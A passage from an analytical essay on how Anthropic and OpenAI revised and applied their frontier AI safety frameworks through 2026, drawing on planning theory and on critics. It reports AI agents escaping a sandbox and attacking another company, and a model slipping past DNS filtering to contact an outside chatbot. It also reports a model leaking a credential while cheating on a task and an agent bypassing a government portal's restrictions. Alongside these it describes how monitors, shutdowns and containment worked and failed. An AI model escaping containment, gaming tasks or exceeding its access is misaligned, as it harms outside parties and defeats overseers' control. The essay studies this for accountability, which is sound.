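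Karnofsky's most troubling point is that the commitments gave Anthropic a reason not to assess its own models honestly. If it had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop on its own, at enormous cost and, he believed, with little public benefit. He felt strong pressure inside the company to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities or that its safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this pressure led to any unreasonable decisions, but he expected it to grow.

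Karnofsky doesn't cite Mintzberg or any other planning theorist, but his point about foresight is close to the fallacy of predetermination, and part of his complaint about goals resembles the fallacy of detachment. The old requirements came from an abstract view of what would make the risk low, whereas for the Roadmap, Anthropic asked the people who would do the work whether they thought each goal was feasible. The pressure to misjudge a threshold has no close counterpart in Mintzberg's three fallacies, since a manufacturer that misses a sales target doesn't usually have to shut down.

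He is defending his own work and his employer, but his account of the pressure is awkward for Anthropic, which makes it more believable. He also credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks on biological and chemical weapons. Inventing the classifiers was only part of the work. Other teams had to build them into the company's products, keep them fast and cheap to run, handle complaints from customers whose harmless questions the classifiers blocked, decide on requests for exemptions, and get partner companies to run the same protections. Most of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. A written goal with the leadership's support, and an officer who tracked it across departments, kept them working on the same problem.

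Karnofsky isn't sure this particular goal deserved so much effort, but he takes the episode as proof that a public goal can move a large company. He thinks embarrassment motivated Anthropic more than the threat of a halt did. If he is right, the Roadmap could have the same effect without the threat. But in 2025 Anthropic had both the public goal and a rule against releasing the model without the safeguards, so this one success doesn't show which mattered more.

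### The objection from trust

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accepts much of this. He thinks a company that isn't going to keep a promise should admit it early, and he observes that almost none of the critics wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had once said it would. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, calling the old policy "obviously unworkable". Habryka thought Anthropic was right to abandon the policy but should still answer for making promises it did not keep.

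They complain that people had relied on those promises. Habryka recalled that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to act otherwise. When someone complained in 2023 that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the person couldn't have read it. After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said that he had described where the lines were and had not promised that they would never move. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, argued that the company and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to promote voluntary promises when governments were more willing to regulate. He asked when Anthropic had decided that its commitments held only in a favorable environment.

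Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, answered that there had been no single moment. Staff could read early discussion of a similar approach in January 2025, and many had seen drafts at least three months before publication. Mowshowitz adds that the board approved the change only shortly before its release. Anthropic repeated its "public commitment" in version 2.2, in May 2025, while employees were discussing how to replace it. Thomas conceded that the first version and many staff statements had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgment, including on his own part.

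Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic has misunderstood the purpose of the anger. No court or regulator enforces a voluntary framework, so the main consequence of breaking a promise is that people get angry. Karnofsky had cited the tendency to treat the policy as a set of hard commitments as one reason to make fewer of them. Mowshowitz thinks this removes the only enforcement the commitments had. He wants Anthropic to say "intending" instead of "committed" from now on, and expects it to release its models almost regardless of the safeguards available. He also sees a pattern, because employees had earlier reassured people that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI ability, and it later did.

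Karnofsky agrees that Anthropic is responsible for the impression of a binding promise, but he objects to treating every loosening as dishonorable. He wants it to be hard to change a good policy for a bad reason, and thinks people should judge each revision by whether it is an improvement. He also says the company can't rewrite its policy whenever it likes, since this revision took a year of hard work. This is a fair answer to people who object to any change, but it is less helpful to outsiders who cannot see the evidence. People ask for a promise partly because they won't be able to judge the merits later, so a company that asks them to judge each revision on its merits is asking them to trust it.

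Several people asked why Anthropic hadn't kept the old policy and used its escape clause if necessary. Karnofsky replied that using the clause would alarm few people, because the evidence of danger would probably still be ambiguous, and that it would teach other companies they could drop safety promises when they became inconvenient. He preferred to change the rule openly and early. He gave a similar reason for not committing to a pause. He thought that a company that stopped alone would look deluded in the political climate of 2026, and that its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire.

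A forum commenter, I.M.J. McInnis, thought Anthropic was treating political will as something outside its control. The company's leaders had publicly played down the idea of a pause for years, and McInnis wanted them to tell the public that competition was forcing them to give up things that mattered for human survival. Chris Painter of METR worried that without a fixed threshold, which at least creates a moment when somebody has to raise the alarm, the danger could grow by small steps that never prompt a decision.

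Williams and Freund were hostile to version 3.0 at first but ended up mildly in favor. They compare three courses that were open to Anthropic. It could have kept the pledge and paused when the time came, but by its own account it would then have fallen behind and lost its influence. It could have kept the pledge and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even if it wasn't. They prefer the third course, which was to drop the pledge, explain why, and offer more openness in return. They value the Risk Reports most, because no other developer explained in a structured way why it was going ahead, or covered its internal models.

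They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the reports. They point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses its own redactions. It could have made further binding commitments without giving up much, such as a minimum staff for the Roadmap's goals or a board vote before the release of very capable models. They also argue that if the problem really is collective action, Anthropic should be pressing much harder for regulation.

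These verdicts differ largely because people had expected different things from the pledge. Williams and Freund had never thought a pause likely, so they thought Anthropic gave up little and gained some openness. People who had believed the pledge lost their main reason for tolerating the company's participation in the race. Mowshowitz would say that Williams and Freund were right about Anthropic and that those who had believed the pledge had good reason to be angry.

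### How the new system has worked so far

Anthropic reported its first two completed Roadmap goals on April 2, 2026, five weeks after version 3.0 took effect. It had launched its ambitious security projects and finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Neither proves much, since starting a project and writing a report are fairly easy.

The jailbreak goal was harder. In February the company had only moderate confidence that it could match all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks of its biological and chemical weapons classifiers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports success on October 6, nearly three months before the target date. The company had built an automated system and compared it with bounties that ran against its biological weapons classifiers from April to September. Anthropic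 judged its own work, but it had published the standard eight months earlier, so outsiders can at least dispute the result. It then added new goals. One is a policy framework on how fast AI development should go, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

The first Risk Report appeared with version 3.0 and the second in August, just within the six-month limit. The August report is 186 pages long and covers two unreleased models, one of which staff were already using heavily, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misaligned models on eight claims and lists ways the argument could fail, such as models being better at concealment than the company believes.

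In the report, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk that models tamper with an organization's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", after three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, during the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, contractors exchanged 133 million messages with models that lacked the bioweapon filters. The gap is a clear case of detachment, because the safeguard existed in the policy but not in part of the company's systems. Its disclosure also counts in favor of the new reports. Version 3.0 obliges Anthropic to disclose where its practice departed from what it had described, and a company that published these reports only for show would probably have left the gap out.

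METR's reviews of the sections on automated research were voluntary, since no report had yet met both conditions for a compulsory review. Anthropic could remove confidential information from what METR published, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the removals affected METR's findings. The August review was more useful to outsiders than Anthropic's own account. Anthropic had written that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version.

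The threshold was a factor of 2, meaning a doubling of the rate of progress, which the policy explains with an example. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, effective progress is 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling the rate puts two years' progress into one, which is 9² = 81-fold. A factor of 1.97 would give 9^1.97, or about 76-fold, and no existing method could reliably tell the two apart. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July 15, the date the review considered.

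Anthropic had meanwhile changed the definition twice. In version 3.0, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one. Under version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company would compare the actual or expected rate of progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 also required the rate to be double the fastest sustained progress the company had ever seen without such help, and further acceleration to be likely, not just possible. Anthropic's reason was sensible, since overall progress would not speed up if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes, and the threshold was meant to catch runaway improvement. But the new definition was harder to meet, and it took effect on July 8, a week before the date on which METR thought it plausible that the models had already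 crossed the threshold.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared the threshold met. Zinner found the announcement in an amendment to the prospectus for the company's share sale, but found no separate statement on its website. Anthropic based the finding on what it expected from future models and its overall pace. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that readers cannot check the finding because some of the forecasts are confidential. The consequences are also unclear under the policy. It requires external review when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic had not said that any existing model had.

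Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be candid once candor had less serious consequences, and the November finding is consistent with that. By his account, a comparable finding under the old policy would have obliged the company to stop or slow down unless it could keep states from stealing its models. Under the new policy, it mostly had to continue work already on its Roadmap. But Anthropic may also have disclosed the finding because it was selling shares, and a company that hides a serious risk from investors can face legal trouble.

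### Was the policy too rigid or too weak?

If Anthropic's policy was too rigid, there should be cases where staff followed its rules after they had good reason to think them harmful. The best example is the three-month testing schedule. Anthropic corrected it after thirteen months, making a modest change and giving a reason that outsiders could assess. The skewed security work of 2025 is another example, though the evidence for it is Karnofsky's judgment alone. Several other early rules did little such damage because the company didn't fully comply with them. It substituted better autonomy tasks when the old ones looked poor, and it never established the sixfold margin in one field.

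If the policy was too weak, we would expect Anthropic to have revised its rules shortly before they would have constrained it, and the dates fit this well. Anthropic dropped the promise to define the next level's tests less than two months before it first activated ASL-3, and excluded more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard in the same month as the activation. On February 10, 2026, it wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached the entry-level researcher threshold. Reaching that threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had contained the risks of misaligned models. Two weeks later, it removed the threshold. Anthropic gave up its pause pledge before any model had triggered it, and said openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels.

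The dates alone don't prove bad faith. People look hardest at a rule when they are about to apply it, so even an honest company will find many of the rule's flaws at that point. In the February case, Anthropic had already promised to publish sabotage risk reports for its most capable models, and on the same day it published one for Claude Opus 4.6. The report did much of what the threshold would have required. Anthropic also kept the ASL-3 protections, the expensive rules it had actually had to obey. And in April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust new powers over external review, which a company that only wanted more freedom would have had no reason to do.

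For version 2.0, Anthropic mostly cited what it had learned about testing, as one would expect if the old rules were too rigid. For version 3.0, it also cited ambiguous tests, but its main reason was that competitors would not follow. It offered no evidence that the strongest safeguards were unnecessary, and it still recommends them to the whole industry. Anthropic changed the rule because it was unwilling to bear the burden alone, not because it had found the danger to be smaller than it had thought.

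Karnofsky argues that a rule can do harm before anyone has to obey it, if it tempts people to misjudge the evidence or leaves them with no sensible way to prepare. This test misses that form of rigidity, and a company would be foolish to wait for visible damage. But the argument only justifies replacing unreachable promises with reachable ones. It doesn't by itself justify making the reachable ones optional. Anthropic chose the Roadmap's goals because it thought it could achieve them, and then declined to bind itself to them. Karnofsky would answer that a reachable goal can still turn out to be a poor use of effort, but that is true of almost any promise.

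By the end of November, Anthropic was holding back more than its policy clearly required. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but now argues for slowing development and for legal limits on its speed, which partly answers the complaint that Anthropic wasn't pressing for regulation.

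In April, Mowshowitz had promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period despite serious harm to itself. In October, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he still thought a company could be the best of the alternatives without being good enough. The new pause applies to general release but not training, and in early December it was only days old. It is voluntary, so Anthropic can end it at any time.

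## OpenAI's framework meets its Critical threshold, April 2025 to December 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy before any of its models reached the levels at which the old rules would have burdened it most. OpenAI was still using the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, when staff found that Astra, a model they had not yet released, might have hacking ability at Critical, the framework's highest level. A few weeks earlier, other OpenAI models had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems. These events are a good test of detachment, the separation Mintzberg criticized between the people who plan and the people who do the work.

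### Rules written with release in mind

OpenAI's first framework had four levels of risk. The 2025 version kept only High and Critical, with OpenAI explaining that staff had not used the lower two when carrying out the policy. A model rated High needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it, and security controls during development.

A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, but OpenAI had not yet specified them in any of the three fields and promised to halt development until it did. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define its next level in time, but OpenAI said only that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical. It would therefore break no commitment if a model reached Critical before the update.

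OpenAI's framework takes competitors into account in two places. One is the escape clause, which covers careless conduct by rivals. The other, less conspicuous, is the Safety Advisory Group's judgment of whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, which also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. A rival's careless release could therefore make OpenAI's own model look acceptable without formal use of the escape clause, and OpenAI must announce an adjustment only if it uses the clause.

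The framework is less thorough about what happens before release. OpenAI recognized that a model with High hacking ability might get past a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running untrusted software. It wrote that such a model, if it could also act alone for long periods, could compromise the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk. But it required protections against a misaligned High model only for "large-scale internal deployment", which doesn't obviously include a test on research machines. The company could choose to examine a model partway through development if its forecasts justified it.

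OpenAI's testing method adds to the danger because staff use the version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best tools available. In a hacking test, they ask this capable model to break into computer systems, so safety depends mostly on the sandbox and the people monitoring the test.

### The breach and the Astra finding

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox during a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents ran on an unreleased model, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). OpenAI immediately paused the research jobs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

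OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the breach. That is reassuring for customers, but it reflects badly on the company, which had effective protections and did not apply them to some of its riskiest work. This is partly excusable, because staff can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to, so they could not have used every product safeguard in the test. But they could have used a monitor for activity outside the assigned task.

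On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations, and it acted without waiting for proof, as it had with biology in 2025. Astra had played no part in the breach. The company paused only the work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model's development specifically because of its hacking ability.

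On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a broader slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to release. That pause lasted two weeks, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff gathered evidence from smaller runs. OpenAI also wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and promised to revise the framework to cover training as well as release.

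### Where the monitoring stopped short

OpenAI's explanation of its earlier monitoring shows most clearly how far its practice had departed from its framework. Staff had concentrated on the two activities they considered riskiest, the internal use of frontier models and large reinforcement learning runs, because both can combine advanced ability with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. The monitoring did not cover all the other training and test runs in which models used tools. A hacking evaluation can combine the same things, so by OpenAI's own reasoning, staff should have monitored those evaluations too.

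Detectors in the new system inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the word or word fragment it produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning over the whole task. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Like the precautionary rules for release, this rule usefully requires staff to justify continuing, so they can stop without first proving danger.

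OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its best released model before Astra. For Astra, the monitoring covers every use with tools. The company has also isolated risky jobs from each other and from the internet, so that breaking out of one job should not by itself give access to other networks.

Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, though OpenAI says the figure varies a great deal between jobs. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI is absorbing this cost while it prepares to go public. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought the effort looked genuine but that whether it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

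### Astra reaches Critical and goes on release

OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical on September 1. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. Staff worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so they built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both.

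OpenAI still had to generalize from a handful of systems to the "many" in its definition, and because it was unsure, it chose the more cautious conclusion. The vagueness did little harm this time because OpenAI had already been restricting the model for more than three weeks.

In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It had restarted the large training run four days earlier. The framework's halt was therefore never a separate step between a Critical finding and permission to continue. This is defensible, because the company had used the preceding weeks to build the protections the halt was meant to produce. But no standard for Critical safeguards was published before the verdict, so outsiders had none to compare those protections with. OpenAI had also expected to make an update before a model reached this level, and had not done so.

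OpenAI did publish some evidence. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring might have caught some of the requests Astra didn't refuse. Staff also built a test modeled on the July breach. It gave an agent a nearly impossible task and the opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. Without the usual product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The test is a good check against a repeat of the July breach but a weaker guide to other kinds of failure.

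Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had begun the release by September 8. The company initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

### Did the threshold cause the slowdown?

One can read these events as a success for the framework. In April 2025, OpenAI described what would count as Critical hacking ability. Sixteen months later it found that a valuable new model might fit the description, told the public within a day, and delayed the model before it had harmed anyone. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign, because a developer should take as long as it needs to meet a safety standard. On this reading, the plan worked better than Mintzberg's critique would lead one to expect.

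But OpenAI got no warning of the July breach from its thresholds. Astra, the first model the company rated Critical, was not involved, so the models that attacked Hugging Face had no such rating. In its September account, OpenAI attributes the two-week training pause to the breach. Fortune does too, and reports that the evidence about Astra led to further restrictions. In August the company had cited both the breach and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. When safeguards fail, the framework requires OpenAI only to check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient.

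The breach probably explains more of the slowdown than the threshold does. The threshold did lead OpenAI to extend monitoring to uses of Astra that its general rules would have left uncovered. Nobody can know whether the company would have reacted as strongly to an ambiguous test result if its agents hadn't just attacked another business.

OpenAI had good reason to look for the problem beforehand. Its own framework mentioned models getting past sandboxes, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to train and develop, as well as to release. When Mintzberg writes about detachment, he usually describes front-line staff who know something that senior managers refuse to hear. At OpenAI, the planners themselves had described the danger, but the company had not turned their description into a rule for the machines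 where staff ran the tests.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that examines OpenAI's corporate restructuring, argues that the nonprofit with final control over OpenAI's safety decisions must answer for how the company handled the breach. Employees had to decide how to test a model of unknown ability, how to supervise it, what to do on discovering that models were coordinating to escape, and how soon to resume. State attorneys general had secured commitments from OpenAI about safety decisions of this kind. OpenAI did bring in the security firm CrowdStrike to help review the breach, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to assess how the models had behaved.

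### One safety team or several

On August 17, a day before OpenAI published its new safeguards, the Financial Times reported that the company had dissolved its Preparedness team, which had tested whether models could help with biological or cyber attacks. According to Goryachev (2026), OpenAI dissolved the team as part of a reorganization ahead of the share sale, about five months after hiring Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run it. The heads of safety and ethics also left.

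To a critic, OpenAI seems to have broken up the group behind its safety framework in the same month that a model approached the framework's highest level. However, the evaluations continue, and senior staff in several teams now run them.

Planning theory partly supports the reorganization. Mintzberg distrusted separate planning departments, and the oil companies Grant studied improved their planning by moving it to the managers who ran the businesses. Testers who sit with the people training a model may hear about problems sooner. But Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's classifiers supports keeping a clear owner, like the officer who tracked that project across departments. If OpenAI spreads the work among several teams and nobody has the authority to follow up with them, the reorganization could widen the gap instead of closing it, and the departures make that more plausible.

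David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, thought the problem was more fundamental than any rule. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes Robinson's essay on why he left after three and a half years. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that rushing from one launch to the next left OpenAI too little room to be careful. He wanted the rigor of a nuclear power plant. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. This is one former employee's strong opinion, though Robinson had seen more launches from the inside than most critics.

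### A second escape

On September 20, an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment while trying to answer a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed*, the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses, and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot.

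The new monitoring closed the gap in detection that OpenAI had admitted in August, but the company still failed to stop the run promptly. The monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. Then the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. Under the August rules, staff were supposed to pause work within 30 minutes if they could not show that a highest-priority alert was false. If an escape to the internet counted as highest-priority, as it surely should have, they exceeded the limit by about two hours.

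OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It decided to start a new training run with better alignment methods rather than resume training the model that had escaped. According to TechSpot, the company planned to resume the other work only after validating its fixes and completing further adversarial tests.

The company disclosed other incidents at about the same time. One internal model had published a researcher's access token, a credential that works like a password, while trying to cheat on a mathematics task. In June, a month before the Hugging Face breach, an agent had bypassed restrictions on an Australian government statistics portal, and the Australian authorities learned of it only in September. Small incidents can provide warnings while doing little harm if a company notices them promptly and acts on them, but the Australian breach took three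 months to come to light, which made it of little use as a warning about the next one.

### Rules built from experience

On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI published guidelines for arguing that a training run is safe before starting or continuing it. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents for every frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases: structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system or activity is acceptably safe in a given setting. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

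*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese account by 卜, describes the procedure. The training team writes an argument covering alignment, containment and monitoring. It must address, for example, whether the model can earn rewards by cheating and whether it behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Another staff member then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team must respond. The documents then go to senior leaders, any one of whom can veto the run. These leaders include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

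The leaders in charge of a run are also accountable for its safety case and the response to any incident, and OpenAI counts this in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. If staff discover something that undermines a safety case, such as a new security flaw, they should begin pausing every run that relies on that case. After a serious incident, OpenAI should investigate how training produced the behavior, notify anyone affected as soon as possible and publish its findings. Several of these rules directly address problems from the preceding months, including the failed shutdown.

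The rules narrow the gap between planners and operators. The team that trains the model must think through the dangers, and the executives who want the results must accept responsibility for them. Much of this looks like what Mintzberg called emergent strategy becoming deliberate. OpenAI first isolated individual jobs after a breach, then learned from another escape, and then wrote general rules. Mintzberg warned against formalizing a pattern before anyone knows whether it works, and OpenAI partly heeded that warning by calling its guidelines early and expecting them to change.

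OpenAI also began looking for failures before they happened. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that staff had meant to isolate. This is a better way to learn than waiting for the next accident, but it works only if the attacking models are at least as inventive as the ones OpenAI wants to contain.

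By November 18, OpenAI had organized its safety measures into three stages covering research, internal use and external release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes training in an environment with no internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically. OpenAI can also stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. That is much faster than the earlier two and a half hours, but a person or automated system must still recognize the danger and give the order before the 35 seconds begin.

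These documents describe practice and do not replace the Preparedness Framework. In a legal compliance document from May 2026, OpenAI (2026) had called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and in early December the April 2025 version still appeared to be current. OpenAI had changed its operations within weeks but left its main public commitments unchanged. This is safer than updating the commitments but not the operations, since a good rule in use protects people even if it is not published in the proper place. But it makes the company harder to hold to account, because its promises are spread across a framework, a set of guidelines and several blog posts, some of which it describes as obligations and others as ideals.

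### Can a safety case become paperwork?

The best-known warning about safety cases is the loss of a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refueling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer had completed the Nimrod's safety case only the year before. In the *Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some thirty years. They treated the work as a paperwork exercise, left many hazards unresolved and missed the danger that probably caused the fire. An independent adviser failed to challenge them.

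An AI developer has reasons to assume that things will turn out well, even without a thirty-year safety record to make it complacent. Robinson complained of an optimistic assumption at OpenAI that problems would get sorted out. A team that has spent months preparing a training run, with expensive chips waiting, will also find it easier to write an argument for going ahead than to find a reason to stop.

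Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that safety cases for advanced AI are likely to fail because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers will therefore fall back on unprincipled judgments, which will tend to favor continuing under commercial pressure. Companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Westover also thinks it is a mistake to block only dangerous releases, and compares this to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may take longer than expected. A company can also do harm without releasing a model, for instance if somebody steals the research ideas behind it.

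*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains why safety methods from older industries are hard to apply to AI. Safety engineers first draw a boundary around the system, usually enclosing what the designer controls. If the boundary is too tight, they leave out risks they are responsible for, but widening it too far makes them answer for things they can't control. They then argue that the system is safe under stated conditions, usually including that people use it as intended. Long, a doctoral student working among safety engineers at the University of York, thinks that trying to follow these steps for highly capable AI immediately raises unsolved scientific problems.

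The July breach illustrates the difficulty. OpenAI's agents left the conditions their testers had set and harmed a company outside any boundary the testers would have drawn. An engineer can specify the weather in which an aircraft may fly without worrying that the aircraft will try to get around that limit, but a safety case for a hacking evaluation has to cover a system that is actively searching for flaws, possibly including flaws in the safety case.

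OpenAI's guidelines partly answer Westover's worry about a release-only scheme. They apply before and during training, so they would make the company slow down or stop earlier, though they would not prevent anyone from stealing its research. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases" and make them short, easy to understand and "home-grown", meaning that the people who operate the equipment should do much of the work themselves. OpenAI does something close to this by making the training team write the argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, also want to rethink the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI by drawing on how other dangerous industries have long used them.

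A dissenting report also addresses the Nimrod problem better than another layer of approval would, because a reviewer who has to find faults is less likely to assume that the system is safe anyway. If nobody can make a convincing case that the system is safe, as Westover expects, an honest safety case should show this and the leaders should veto the run.

The weakness is that everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The colleague who writes the dissent may need the training team's goodwill next month, and the executives answer to the same chief executive, who wants better models. The guidelines give internal oversight bodies access to the safety cases and auditors enough access to check them, but they don't give auditors a veto. Performance reviews could encourage or discourage caution, since a company can reward a leader for stopping a dubious run or for getting many runs approved without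 incident. The process would be more convincing with a known case of a dissenting report stopping a run.

### A call for shared thresholds

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, then proposed common limits on AI development across the industry, as Stanciuc (2026) reported on November 23 in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. At the end of the month, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published a joint essay. They want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The limits would rise as confidence in safety grew. Altman and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control even a fully aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

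In the 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a careless rival got ahead. In the new essay, it instead argues for common standards so that a cautious company does not lose ground to a careless one. It says its own September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

Pachocki suggested perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity indicates how well a model predicts text. If a text has *N* tokens and the model gave the *i*-th token a probability of *pᵢ* before seeing it, then

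perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely choices each time. If the probability were one in two, the perplexity would be 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, which tends to go with greater general ability.

The measure is attractive because it changes smoothly and does not run out of hard questions the way a benchmark does. But like Magic's programming score, it precisely measures something only loosely connected to danger. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't fully capture what a model gains from reasoning at length before it answers. Outsiders also can't check the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from the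 company's private code. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), Altman and Brockman would use perplexity alongside other tests and would have the first safety check assess how well people can monitor a model.

That check is well chosen, given what had gone wrong since July. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first threshold would be or how a developer would pass the check, so their proposal is about as developed as OpenAI's own Critical safeguards were in April 2025. They also did not say who would enforce the limits, although OpenAI had separately called for mandatory national safety requirements in September.

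## Laws require frameworks that developers may rewrite, 2025 to 2028

Frontier safety frameworks were already legally required in California and the European Union when OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements in September 2026. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission gained the power to fine AI developers that August. New York will require frameworks from January 2027 and Illinois from January 2028. A developer that breaks its own framework now risks a fine, rather than little more than embarrassment. But legislators let developers write and rewrite their own thresholds.

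### What the four regimes demand

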